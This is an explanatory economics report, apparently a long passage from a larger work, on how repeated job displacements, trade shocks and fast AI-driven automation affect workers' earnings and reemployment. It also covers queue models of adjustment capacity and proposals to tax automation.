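A loss of around 20% six or more years after the first displacement is close to the 25% that people lose in the year after a single one. But some of these people had lost their latest job only a year or two earlier, when losses are near their largest, so the comparison does not show that the second displacement hurt more than the first. The pattern fits a series of recoveries that kept starting over.

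Suppose a worker's earnings shortfall shrinks in equal steps from 25% in the first year to 1% in the sixth, and each new displacement sets it back to 25%. Over 12 years, a worker displaced once would lose an average of 7% of earnings a year. Two displacements six years apart would raise the average to 13%, and three displacements four years apart would raise it to 18%. These figures could be too low, because they assume that a new loss replaces whatever remained of the old one. If the losses add up instead, a worker displaced again after four years would have a shortfall of about 31% in the fifth year, made up of 25% from the new displacement and 6% left over from the first.

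### Is the second loss really to blame?

People who lose several jobs might have had worse prospects all along. Stevens found that multiple job losses were not heavily concentrated in any identifiable group, and her method controls for whatever stays constant about a person. It can't control for things that change, such as a worsening illness or an occupation that is shrinking everywhere. The survey also groups people who were fired with people who were laid off, so a few of the repeat losses may be due to the worker's conduct and wouldn't count as displacement.

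Krolikowski raises a different problem with the comparison group. Most studies compare displaced workers with people who never lose a job during the period studied, and those people are unusually lucky. Suppose every worker has a 15% chance each year of losing that year's pay and always returns to full pay afterward, so that losing a job does no lasting harm. Workers who lost a job in 2000 would still appear to earn 15% less on average in every later year than the comparison group, because that group excludes anyone who loses a job in those years.

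Compared with never-displaced workers, displaced workers in the survey had an earnings loss of about 25% ten years after displacement. The loss was under 5% when Krolikowski compared them with everyone who had kept their job in the year of the displacement, including people who lost it later. The smaller figure may be too low, because this comparison counts later job losses as separate events even if the first one caused them. Assuming that the first loss caused all of the extra risk of later ones, he estimates the ten-year loss at about 9%. On these estimates, later job losses caused by the first one add at most about 4 or 5 percentage points.

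Krolikowski thinks Stevens's approach errs in the other direction. It measures losses after a worker's most recent displacement, so it leaves the cost of any later job loss out of the cost of the first. Her 1% is a reasonable estimate for someone who stays employed, but a newly displaced worker may not.

Washington State's payroll records suggest a different cause. Most states record only what each employer paid, but Washington also records hours, so economists can separate lower hourly pay from less work. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, found that people displaced there during the Great Recession lost earnings mainly because their hourly wage dropped at once and recovered slowly. More than half of the wage loss came from losing a good match, meaning a job in which the worker and employer suited each other unusually well.

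In Washington, the loss of employer pay premiums explained only 17% of displaced workers' earnings losses, and 70% of these workers moved to employers that paid the same premium or a higher one. Fallick and colleagues found a conflicting result in five states, where such premiums accounted for about half of the change in earnings. Their sample included people who left their jobs for any reason, not only displaced workers, but that may not explain the whole gap.

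If Lachowska and colleagues are right, a single displacement can cause a long-lasting loss. A second displacement soon afterward might do less harm than the first, because the worker has had little time to find or build another good match with an employer. But a worker displaced every few years might never regain a good match. The Washington results therefore weaken the claim that repeated job loss explains most of the damage from ordinary displacement, but they give little reason to think that repeated waves would be harmless.

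### Why the next job is less secure

Job losses come in series partly because new jobs are less secure. *Job Mobility and Unemployment Risk* (Clymo, Denderski and colleagues, 2023) finds in three American household surveys that the chance of losing a job is 2.5% a month in the first few months and then settles at 0.5%. If "the first few months" means three, a new hire has about an 11% chance of losing the job within a year, compared with about 6% for someone already past those months.

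The risk of layoff also differs between employers. Jarosch (2023), in *Searching for Job Security and the Consequences of Job Loss*, describes a labor market in which unemployed workers tend to start again in less secure jobs. If they aren't laid off again, they gradually move to safer, better-paid jobs. A layoff makes them start over in jobs where another layoff is more likely.

An earlier version (2021) of Jarosch's paper tests this with German social security records from 1975 to 2010. Some employers send workers into unemployment at persistently higher rates than others, even after adjusting for differences between their workers. The average risk of becoming unemployed is 0.76% a month, and a typical gap between employers is about 1.1 percentage points. Better-paying employers tend to be safer, and people who move directly from one job to another go to slightly safer employers on average.

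The study then follows nearly 32,000 German workers who had been with an employer for at least three years before they lost their jobs and began receiving unemployment benefits. They did considerably worse than similar workers who had kept their jobs that year:

- In the following year they were more than 10 percentage points likelier to lose a job again.
- Their risk of losing a job had not quite returned to normal after 20 years.
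- Over those 20 years they lost 21.3% of the earnings they would otherwise have had, after discounting later years by 5% a year.
- Lower employment accounted for roughly 45% of the loss, and lower wages for the rest.

This comparison avoids the main problem that Krolikowski identified, because it doesn't require the workers who kept their jobs that year to keep them afterward. Selection remains a concern because the displaced workers had been earning about a fifth less than the sample average, and Jarosch could adjust for their earlier earnings but not for everything an employer might know about them. Among workers displaced in mass layoffs, where employers have less room to pick out weaker workers, the early losses were larger but faded faster. Mass layoffs are also closer to what happens in a trade shock.

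The German estimates suggest why repeated job losses can reduce earnings by more than the pay missed while out of work. Each extra month out of work lowered the starting wage in the next job by about 0.6%. Each layoff also interrupted the worker's search for a better employer. In simulations based on these estimates, the skill lost while out of work and the interrupted search initially lowered wages by about the same amount, but the lost skill mattered more over time.

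Much the same pattern could arise if most jobs are equally safe at the start, but bad matches end early as workers and employers discover that they don't suit each other. Anyone who changes jobs would then face the higher risk again, including people who move by choice. Jarosch's finding that movers reach safer employers favors the ladder explanation, but both could be partly right.

Clymo and colleagues argue that even before any layoff, people may stay in safe but unproductive jobs instead of moving to better ones, because new jobs are risky and workers can't fully insure themselves. During a trade shock, that caution can leave workers worse off. High-wage workers in industries exposed to competition from China seem to have done relatively well partly by leaving before the layoffs. But a worker who leaves early gives up the security of a long-held job, and that choice is harder if the next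 wave may hit the new job.

### When each layoff destroys skill

In *The European Unemployment Dilemma* (1998), Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent use a model to explain why Western European unemployment was low until the 1970s and then stayed high, although generous benefits had existed for much of that time. Workers in the model gain skill while employed and lose it while unemployed, and their benefits depend on what they earned in their last job. Ljungqvist and Sargent attribute the change to greater economic turbulence, meaning that a layoff became more likely to destroy a large part of a worker's skill at once.

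Suppose a furniture maker earned $900 a week and unemployment benefits replace 70% of that, or $630. In a calm economy, the furniture maker's skills are still worth about $900 to another employer, so a new job pays about $270 more than benefits. But if the layoff happens because those skills have lost value, and the best available job pays $675, working brings in only $45 more than benefits and the furniture maker has little reason to search hard. If skills fade during the search and lower the best offer by another 7%, it falls below the benefit.

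The model predicts that generous benefits do little harm when laid-off workers keep their skills, but lead to high long-term unemployment in turbulent times, when laid-off workers lose skills. A country with low benefits has much less unemployment in the same turbulence because people have to take worse jobs, but their earnings still fall.

The model needs care when applied to repeated waves, because turbulence in it means more skill lost per layoff, not more layoffs. More frequent layoffs would put more people in the furniture maker's position. They might also make people less willing to accept low pay while rebuilding their skills, if they expect the new job to disappear too. But a worker who takes the $675 job and then loses it gets benefits of only about $470. Past earnings therefore have the most influence after the first big loss, and what happens later depends largely on whether the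 worker has gone back to work in the meantime.

The main objection, raised by Wouter den Haan, Christian Haefke and Garey Ramey in 2005, is that workers who quit may lose skills as well. When they included even a small risk of this in their model, workers held on to their jobs more tightly, and unemployment fell as turbulence rose. Isaac Baley, Ljungqvist and Sargent later replied that this reversal depends on assuming that workers gain little by changing jobs. With larger gains, people keep changing jobs and turbulence raises unemployment again. The dispute is about how large those gains are, which economists can only estimate indirectly.

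The model also fits some countries better than others. Regular American unemployment benefits run out too soon to explain why someone would stay out of work for years. Disability benefits or the longer income support that TAA once paid might explain it. The American evidence on skill loss is mixed. Fallick and colleagues considered gradual skill loss unlikely. A sudden loss at layoff, as in the model, should also have hurt people who moved straight to a new employer.

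### Different shocks, different regions

*Trade Shocks and the Shifting Landscape of U.S. Manufacturing* (Eriksson, Russ and colleagues, 2019) attributes the limited overlap between the places hit by Japanese imports and those later hit by Chinese imports to the way industries relocate as they mature. A new industry usually starts in places with educated workers, high wages and many inventors. As production becomes routine, factories move to places where labor is cheaper.

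The industries that later faced Chinese competition followed this path within the United States. In 1910 they were in the leading manufacturing regions, with high levels of schooling and many patents. By 1990 they had moved to places with lower wages, less education and higher unemployment. Japanese competition between 1975 and 1985 affected industries at an earlier stage, and the places most exposed to it were not unusually poor or badly educated. So the timing of a shock helped determine which places it hit. Some of the towns hit by Chinese competition in the 2000s had gained their factories when older industrial areas lost them.

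Eriksson and colleagues also found that the same exposure to China raised unemployment more in places where the affected industries had already been cutting the most jobs between 1960 and 1980. The paper gives the extra rise as "0.25 basis point", but it probably means 0.25 percentage points, because a quarter of a basis point would be far too small to notice. The harm was also greater in places with high factory wages and smaller in places with more college graduates.

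One possible reason is that some firms had stayed in expensive locations only because they had already paid for their buildings and machines. A factory that would have closed gradually over 15 years may close at once when cheaper imports arrive. This is the closest evidence in the trade research that an earlier blow makes a later one worse. But the earlier blow was a slow decline, not a distinct shock, and the declining places may have had other weaknesses.

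The comparison over time is also hard to interpret. Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Mariel Schwartz, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found that manufacturing losses reduced local employment less in the 1980s than in the 2000s. Eriksson and colleagues attribute this to differences between the places affected, since those hit in the 2000s were less able to move into new industries. Alternatively, the later losses may have done more damage because two decades of decline had already used up the easier forms of adjustment. Both explanations fit the averages, and choosing between them would require comparing similar places with different histories of job loss.

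Regional totals can also hide repeated harm to particular groups. Mary Kate Batistich and Timothy Bond found that Japanese competition reduced Black manufacturing employment in exposed areas. White manufacturing employment rose as factories hired more educated workers, so the total number of factory jobs barely changed. A region could look unaffected by one shock even though many of its residents enter the next with less work experience and lower savings.

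### NAFTA, then China

The textile and clothing towns of the American Southeast come closest to a test of two trade shocks in a row. NAFTA began removing tariffs on Mexican goods in 1994, and China joined the WTO in 2001. Textiles and clothing were vulnerable to both, and China also competed heavily with the region's furniture makers.

Jiwon Choi, Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues (2024), in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, compared counties by how much their 1990 employment depended on industries vulnerable to NAFTA. Employment in the vulnerable counties began to fall behind in the mid-1990s and did not catch up. Government transfers, such as disability and unemployment benefits, offset only a small part of the loss. American places exposed to Chinese imports needed 12 years, on average, to regain their job counts. Only seven years separated the two shocks, so many of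 these counties probably had not recovered from the first when the second arrived.

This shows that shocks can overlap in the same places, but not that they compound. Economists estimating the effect of NAFTA try to remove the effect of Chinese imports, and vice versa. That is the right way to measure one shock at a time, but it usually assumes that the two effects add up. Suppose NAFTA alone eliminates 3 jobs per 100 adults in one county, and Chinese imports alone eliminate 4 per 100 in a similar county. If a similar county hit by both loses 7, the effects add up. If it loses 9, the first shock made the second one worse. If it loses 5, some of the jobs that Chinese imports would have eliminated were already gone.

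An earlier shock can remove jobs that a later one might otherwise have destroyed. In textiles, for example, a mill that moved to Mexico in 1997 could not close because of Chinese imports in 2003. A second wave can therefore destroy fewer jobs in a place than the first and still leave more people out of work, if those who lost jobs the first time are still looking. A test of whether the second wave did more harm would need to track the employment rate as well as the jobs lost in each wave.

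### Repeated recessions

Recessions offer more repeated shocks to study than trade does. In *The Evolution of Local Labor Markets after Recessions* (2024), Brad Hershbein and Bryan Stuart studied the five US recessions between 1973 and 2009. After each one, employment and population stayed lower in the areas that had lost more jobs than in other areas. Employment rates and earnings per person also stayed lower there, so people moving away had not solved the problem for those who remained.

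The next recession usually arrived within six to eleven years, so an area that did badly in two in a row would have started the second with a lower employment rate than it had before the first. However, Hershbein and Stuart estimated each recession's effects separately, so their results don't establish that a weakened area loses more jobs in the next downturn. A recession may also speed up a decline that was coming anyway, like the factory closures Eriksson and colleagues describe, in which case the recession caused only part of the lasting gap.

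Danny Yagan's research on the Great Recession shows that differences in who lives where do not fully explain such gaps. Using tax records to follow individuals, he found that people who had lived in the worst-hit areas in 2007 were still less likely to be employed in 2015 than similar people from elsewhere, even if they had since moved away. That makes it more plausible that a new shock would hit many of the people hurt by the last one, at least if it came within a decade.

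### Following workers through several technologies

No published study appears to follow the same workers through a sequence of technology shocks. Stevens and Jarosch observed people who lost several jobs for any reason, so they count a furniture maker who lost one job to imports and another to a restaurant's bankruptcy the same as a typist displaced by one kind of software and then another. The difference matters because the typist has lost two sets of skills to related causes, and the next job the typist is qualified for may also be exposed.

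Part of the problem is a lack of suitable data. Researchers would need records that track individuals' occupations for decades, but most American payroll records list employer and pay, not occupation. Researchers would also need to know when each technology reached each workplace, which is much harder to observe than imports.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, 2024) examines how a single technology affected American telephone operators, whose work disappeared as cities adopted mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940. Because cities switched at different times, the study compares operators whose exchanges had switched with operators whose exchanges had not. Ten years later, the affected operators were less likely to be working, and those who had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Young women entering the labor market afterward found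 other work, much of it in offices and restaurants. The study does not follow the former operators into a second displacement.

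## Does the pace of displacement matter if the total is the same?

Economic models suggest that the pace matters even if the total is the same, because training programs, placement services and employers can move only so many displaced workers into new jobs each year. If employers automate the same tasks in less than a third of the time, people wait longer for new jobs, and in one model from November 2026 the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good rises from 8% to 26%. But economists haven't measured how many workers can be moved into new jobs each year, and slower automation delays productivity gains.

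### The same job losses, sooner

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, compares transitions that automate the same amount of work at different speeds. In each, AI eventually takes over 35% of all labor tasks. A tenth of that has already happened at the start, and the rest displaces 31.5% of the workforce. In a US workforce of about 170 million, that would be more than 50 million people, compared with the roughly one million American factory jobs that Chinese imports eliminated in the 2000s.

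Adoption follows an S-curve, in which a few firms adopt the technology at first, many adopt it within a short period, and the last ones follow slowly. Job losses therefore peak in the middle of the transition, and the peak is higher when adoption is faster. The peaks and their timing in the table follow from Levy Yeyati's formulas.

| | Slow transition | Fast transition |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
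| Peak job losses, as a share of the workforce | 2.6% a year | 8.8% a year |
| Time until the peak | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Total displaced, as a share of the workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Share of displaced workers who persistently exit | 8% | 26% |

Displaced workers join a queue for retraining and placement. The number who find new work each year is

$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-\rho U/Z}\right)$$

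where $U$ is the number of people in the queue, $Z$ is adjustment capacity, and $\rho$ is the rate at which people would find new work if there were no crowding. Levy Yeyati sets $\rho$ at 1.26 a year, based on how quickly displaced workers in US training programs finish their courses and find jobs. At that rate the average wait is about nine and a half months. His main scenario sets $Z$ at 2.625% of the workforce a year, which equals the peak of job losses in the slow transition.

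The formula gives these results for queues of different lengths:

| People in the queue, as a share of the workforce | Finding work, as a share of the workforce | Rate per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% a year | 1.00 a year |
| 4% | 2.2% a year | 0.56 a year |
| 10% | 2.6% a year | 0.26 a year |

When the queue is short, the number of people finding work grows almost in step with it, but once it is long, extra people mostly add to everyone's wait. For about the first four and a half years of the fast transition, employers lay off workers faster than the system can place them. By a rough calculation, over 28% of the workforce loses jobs in that time, and at most 12% could find new ones.

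### Why more people stop working

Workers in the model can leave the labor force while they wait in the queue, for example by claiming disability insurance or retiring. Chances to leave come at random, about once every three and a half years on average, and workers take them if leaving is worth more to them than staying.

Faster automation makes staying less attractive because new jobs take longer to find. These jobs also pay less for a while because many retrained people start looking for similar work at the same time.

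Levy Yeyati assumed an 8% exit rate to match a January 2024 government survey of displaced workers, in which the rate was 4% among people aged 20–34, 6% among those aged 35–54 and 18% among those aged 55–67. The survey recorded people's status at only one point in time, so some of those counted as exits may have returned to work later.

He based his assumption about how workers respond to a longer wait on research finding that ten extra weeks of unemployment benefits lowered the monthly chance of leaving the labor force by about half a percentage point. He also assumed that a quarter of these departures are lasting. The 26% follows from these assumptions and the longer queue. With half the capacity, the exit rate is 24% in the slow transition and 45% in the fast one.

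The ages of the displaced workers also matter. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a companion paper, assumes that older workers complete retraining at 60% of the rate of younger ones and are quicker to give up. In its model, the best transition from 10% to 90% adoption takes about 12.6 years when young workers make up 75% of the displaced, and about 18 years when they make up 35%.

### How large a productivity gain would justify the speed?

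A faster transition also brings benefits sooner. Suppose AI eventually raises productivity by 10%. Four years in, productivity would be 8.4% higher in the fast transition and 1.9% higher in the slow one. The question is whether those earlier gains outweigh the extra time people spend out of work.

Levy Yeyati estimates that the fast transition produces a net gain in economic output only if AI eventually raises productivity by at least 12.0%. About two-thirds of that threshold comes from people leaving the labor force, and the rest from people spending longer in the queue. The threshold falls to 7.2% if he values time outside the labor force at 58% of the earnings people give up.

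He compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of AI's productivity gain. One, based on the hours workers say they save, is 1.4%. The OECD's lower and upper cases are 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the OECD's upper case would justify the fast transition, and only when time outside the labor force has value.

The threshold depends on capacity, though not in a straight line:

| Adjustment capacity, as a share of the workforce | Gain needed, counting output only | Gain needed, valuing time outside the labor force |
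|---|---|---|
| 5.25% a year | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| 2.63% a year | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| 1.31% a year | 15.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.44% a year | 13.6% | 7.6% |

The threshold is lower at the smallest capacity than in the row above because so many people already leave the labor force in the slow transition that speeding it up does less additional harm. The outcome is still worse overall.

The total amount of automation matters about as much as capacity. If AI eventually takes over 25% of tasks instead of 35%, the 7.2% threshold falls to 3.8%. At 45%, it rises to 9.9%.

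### The cost to other people in the queue

An employer deciding when to automate has little reason to consider that each layoff lengthens the wait for everyone else in the queue. Levy Yeyati estimates that one extra displacement at the peak of the slow transition costs society about 2.5 years of average earnings, with 1.22 years from the displaced worker's own transition and 1.29 from the effect on others in the queue.

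Average earnings in his data are about $74,000 a year, so the cost to others is roughly $95,000. Five years after the peak, that cost is about $34,000. Part of the drop occurs because he discounts later costs, but discounting alone would lower the figure only to about $78,000.

Suppose an employer gains $40,000 by automating a job at the peak instead of five years later, even after fully compensating the displaced worker. The employer would go ahead, although waiting would save other job seekers about $61,000. Firms may therefore automate too quickly even if they treat their own workers well. The cost to others depends on crowding, and doubling the capacity cuts it by about three-quarters.

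### What happens when a second wave arrives

Levy Yeyati models one transition, so this example is an illustration based on his formula, not one of his results. Suppose 4% of the workforce loses jobs all at once, adjustment capacity is 2.625% of the workforce a year, and nobody leaves the labor force. After one year, about half of the displaced workers have found jobs, leaving 2.0% of the workforce in the queue.

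If another 4% then lose their jobs, the queue contains 6.0% of the workforce. The second group initially finds work at a rate of 0.41 a year, compared with 0.56 for the first group. The table shows how the result changes with the time between waves.

| Time between waves | Still in the queue from the first wave | Second group's initial rate of finding work | Share of the second group in work after a year |
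|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% of the workforce | 0.41 a year | 39% |
| 2 years | 0.8% | 0.49 a year | 45% |
| 3 years | 0.3% | 0.54 a year | 48% |
| 5 years | Almost none | 0.56 a year | 49% |

With no crowding, 72% would have jobs after a year. Most of the delay in this example therefore comes from the size of each wave, and some comes from the overlap between waves.

Repeated waves can lengthen the queue of displaced workers. If a 4% wave arrives every two years, the queue just before each new wave eventually settles at about 1.5% of the workforce. But if waves of that size arrive more often than about every 18 months, job losses exceed capacity on average and the queue grows without limit. With a wave every year, the queue is 2.0% of the workforce before the second wave, 3.7% before the third and 5.2% before the fourth.

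In practice, some people would stop looking for work before the queue grew that long, so a shorter queue would be a poor sign of recovery.

The five-year result depends on the assumed capacity. If capacity were a quarter as large, 0.8% of the workforce, or a fifth of the first wave, would still be in the queue after five years. The example also assumes that the jobs people move into are safe. If the second wave hits those jobs, some workers will be in the queue twice, and fewer places will be hiring as the number of job seekers grows.

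### How much capacity is there?

Levy Yeyati tests a range of values for capacity because he has no measurement of it. He also assumes the shape of the formula, although a common alternative gives a similar threshold of 7.4%. His model adds the productivity gain separately and leaves out jobs that higher productivity might create elsewhere in the economy.

Public training reaches far fewer people than in his main scenario. The US Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report* counts 37,119 displaced workers who received training between July 2024 and June 2025 under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main US workforce law. The training cost $270 million, or $7,285 per person. A capacity of 2.625% of the workforce would mean training about 4.5 million people a year, roughly 120 times as many. At the same cost per person, that would cost about $32 billion a year.

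The law's other programs narrow the gap only a little. The US Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2024 Participants Served Among Core WIOA Programs* shows that 109,506 people received training under the adult program and 34,956 under the youth program. Even if nobody is counted in more than one program, they bring the total to about 182,000 trainees, or 4% of the assumed capacity. The public employment service reached 2.6 million people, but it mainly helps them look for jobs.

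This doesn't show that Levy Yeyati's capacity figure is too high, because the figure covers every route to a new job, and most displaced workers find work without public training. But it means employers' hiring would have to provide nearly all of the capacity, and employers tend to hire less in a downturn. Capacity can also grow during a transition, but if it grows by 5% a year, the productivity gain needed to justify the fast transition falls only from 7.2% to 6.5%.

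### Other reasons firms might automate too fast

**Workers can't borrow.** A laid-off worker who expects to earn a good salary in three years may still struggle to pay this year's rent. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms ignore this problem when deciding how much to automate. Displaced workers lose the most income in the early years, when they need money most and can't borrow against later earnings. A government that can't fully make up the lost income can therefore improve on the market by slowing automation, even if it doesn't care about inequality.

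Beraja and Zorzi calibrated their model to the American economy, including how wages in different occupations have changed since 1980. Under the best policy they found, half of the automation takes 22 years instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%.

The overall gain is small, at 0.20%, and sensitive to how the model works. An earlier version of *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) put it at 4%. Still, Beraja and Zorzi calculate that giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per person, and far more in total than TAA spent.

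In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) argue for gradual change on grounds of fairness between people who happen to be in different jobs when a shock arrives. They estimate that only 1.8% of workers a year moved out of the jobs that Chinese imports disrupted, and 2.7% a year out of routine jobs exposed to automation.

These rates are far lower than Levy Yeyati's 1.26 a year, but they aren't directly comparable, because Lehr and Restrepo's figures include people who stay in a shrinking occupation at lower pay, while his covers people already in training. Still, at a rate of 2.7% a year, half of the affected workers would be in the same kind of job 25 years later, so waves five years apart would overlap almost completely.

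Lehr and Restrepo also study Colombia, which cut tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. They conclude that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level ten years after the reform began. The rapid cut would have made sense only if about 20% of workers could move to new jobs each year, compared with the 3% they estimate.

**New skills arrive with new generations.** Technologies differ in how quickly existing workers can learn the jobs they create. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) use census data on men's jobs to compare the spread of electricity and assembly lines in American factories after 1900 with the spread of computers after 1980.

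Employment in factory occupations grew soon after 1900, and older and younger workers contributed about equally. In the occupations that used computers most, pay rose quickly between 1980 and 2000, but employment grew only after 2000, and all of that growth came from younger workers. The researchers attribute the difference to skills, because the tasks in the factory jobs of 1900 were closer to what other workers already did.

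Their work suggests a limit on how fast the workforce can change, though it isn't evidence that firms adopted computers too fast. If adjustment depends on young people entering work, as it largely did in the places hit by Chinese imports, a second wave ten years after the first would affect many of the same older workers before younger ones had replaced them.

**Laid-off workers spend less, which reduces firms' sales.** *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that sell in the same market and each choose how many jobs to automate. In the model, a firm keeps all the savings from a layoff but bears only a fraction of the lost spending.

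Suppose seven firms compete, a worker earns $50,000 and AI can do the job for $15,000. Automating the job saves the firm $35,000 before setup costs. If other income replaces 30% of the worker's pay, and the worker would have spent half of the lost income on these firms' products, the firms together lose $17,500 in sales. The firm that automates bears only a seventh of that loss, or $2,500. It will therefore automate jobs that cost up to $32,500 to convert, although the firms as a group lose money on any job that costs more than $17,500 to convert.

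With these numbers and many more competitors, firms would automate twice as much as would be best for them collectively. If displaced workers instead move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little, because those workers then spend more.

The model covers a single decision about how much to automate, so it is of little use for judging the right pace. Its simplifications also probably make the effect look large. In the main version, owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and no central bank can cut interest rates when spending falls. The loss of demand matters more if many industries lay people off at once, which is another reason overlapping waves could do more harm than separate ones.

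### Taxes that slow automation temporarily

Several of these economists propose taxing automation, and most want the tax to fade as workers adjust.

| Proposal | Highest rate | When the tax fades |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi, on automation | 5% at first, rising to 7% over ten years | About zero by year 25 |
| Lehr and Restrepo, on automation of routine jobs | 7.5–10%, from 1985 to 1995 | 1% by 2020 in the fastest version |
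| Lehr and Restrepo, on Chinese imports | 5–10%, from 1991 to 2000 | 1% by 2005 in the fastest version |

Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the automation tax would have fully offset the losses of workers in routine jobs, equivalent to 1–3% of their lifetime welfare. The import tax would have done much less for workers who faced Chinese competition, reducing their losses from 9.5–12% to just under 9%.

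Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the lost sales that fall on other firms. In the example above, that would be $15,000. In their model, a tax on profits wouldn't change how much firms automate, because it reduces the reward from every choice in the same proportion. A universal basic income wouldn't change it either. Retraining would help by raising displaced workers' incomes, and the tax could pay for it.

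Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the US already encourages too much automation by taxing workers more heavily than equipment. They estimate that taxing both at the best rates would raise employment by about 4%. Removing that bias would slow automation without a special tax on AI.

South Korea came close to testing a robot tax in 2018, when it cut large firms' tax credit for investing in automation from 7% to 3%. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, found that automation investment fell sharply in industries where the cut affected many firms. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a think tank that opposes robot taxes, reports that Korean industries installed 28% fewer robots than their Japanese counterparts. The average effect on employment was not statistically significant.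 Governments can therefore slow automation with fairly small tax changes, but it is less clear that doing so saves many jobs.

### The case against slowing down

Slowing adoption has drawbacks even in the models that favor it. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) argues that governments should raise money for retraining and welfare from other sources, because a tax on AI use makes adoption more expensive. Brookings raises a similar objection to taxes on robots and suggests taxing the automated services that consumers buy instead. Firms may also adopt new technology too slowly if others can learn from their experience for free. Lehr and Restrepo leave this effect out of their model and note that any tax would be added to whatever subsidy corrected for it.

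They also distinguish taxing a technology from holding back its development. They find no benefit from slowing technical progress, whether the source of displacement is the automation of routine jobs or Chinese competition, even without a tax in place. A small tax mainly discourages uses that were barely worthwhile, and the government can return the revenue to households, whereas slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no money. By this reasoning, a government worried about displacement should try to slow the adoption of AI in particular jobs before it tries to slow AI research.

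A tax could also come at the wrong time. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that a government should start taxing AI only when office and professional workers begin to consider moving to manual jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, September 2026) reports on an American bill to tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The revenue would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment.

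Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, object to any fixed tax because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. A tax designed for the first case would do a lot of harm in the second. They propose a national sales tax on AI use whose rate rises when AI lowers real wages or raises unemployment, and turns into a subsidy when wages rise.

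Such a rule is useful when the future is uncertain, but it can respond only after the damage begins to appear in the data. In Levy Yeyati's fast transition, 4.6% of the workforce would lose their jobs in the first year.

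## How closely does AI resemble a trade shock?

AI is unlikely to concentrate job losses in a few factory regions, as the China shock did. The workers most exposed to AI are better educated, better paid and spread far more evenly across the country than those exposed to the China shock, and their employers mostly expect to gain from AI. These differences should make a single wave of AI displacement easier to absorb than a trade shock of the same size. They offer less protection against repeated waves, which could leave displaced workers with fewer growing regions and occupations to move into.

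### Who is exposed, and where

*AI versus the China Shock*, a 2026 paper by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, compares workers exposed to AI with workers exposed to the China shock. It measures China shock exposure for every worker in an industry as the growth of Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007 as a share of the industry's output. About 82% of American workers had no exposure. Only about 5%, or 6 million people, worked in industries where the increase was 15 percentage points or more, all of them in manufacturing. The increase was 77 points in footwear and 70 points in toys and sporting goods.

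There are no import figures for AI, so EIG used a measure that Tyna Eloundou and co-authors published in 2024. Human reviewers and an early version of the AI model GPT-4 judged whether AI, with extra software if necessary, could at least halve the time each work task takes. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this test. Nobody knows how high that share must be before jobs disappear, so EIG tried several cutoffs, and the table shows the broadest and the narrowest.

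| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | At least 50% of tasks exposed to AI | At least 90% of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% | Under 1% |
| Education | Most have a high-school degree or less; 6% have an advanced degree | 17% have a high-school degree or less; 18% have an advanced degree | Three times as many have an advanced degree as a high-school degree or less |
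| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% | Nearly two-thirds |

Part of the education gap exists because Americans now spend longer in school. But workers exposed to Chinese imports were also less educated than the workforce of their own time, and the share with no education beyond high school was 10 percentage points higher among them. Among AI-exposed workers, that share is 14 to 24 points lower than in today's workforce.

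AI and Chinese imports differ just as much in geographic concentration. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average zone's exposure, and the next 40 had 3.2 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average.

Those ratios don't show how high average exposure is. By a rough calculation, if 5% of workers in a typical zone were highly exposed to Chinese imports, about 29% of workers in the ten hardest-hit zones were. At EIG's broadest cutoff, 27% of workers in a typical zone are exposed to AI. Such a zone could therefore have about as large an exposed share as the worst-hit factory regions did, though almost no zone would at the narrowest cutoff.

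### Why exposure is not displacement

EIG's import figures measure competition that had already arrived, while its AI figures estimate what the technology could do. Even in the China shock, most exposed workers did not lose their jobs. EIG compares 1 to 2 million lost jobs with 6 million highly exposed workers, a ratio of between a sixth and a third. If AI displaced the same proportion, it would eliminate 4.5% to 9% of all jobs at the broadest exposure cutoff and at most about 0.3% at the narrowest. EIG notes that there is no evidence yet on which cutoff is right.

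One reason exposure may not reduce employment is that lower prices can increase demand. Suppose 100 bookkeepers learn to do each client's accounts in half the time. If lower prices lead clients to buy 2.5 times as much bookkeeping, the firms need 125 bookkeepers. If clients buy only 1.2 times as much, the firms need 60.

Automation's effect on workers also depends on which tasks remain. David Autor, one of the economists who measured the China shock, gave Mounk several examples in *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*. Accountants moved from bookkeeping to planning and forecasting. Ride-hailing apps made knowledge of a city's streets unnecessary, so more people could drive for a living and existing drivers faced new competition. The number of bank tellers at first rose alongside cash machines, because cheaper branches led banks to open more of them, but it later fell as customers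 moved online.

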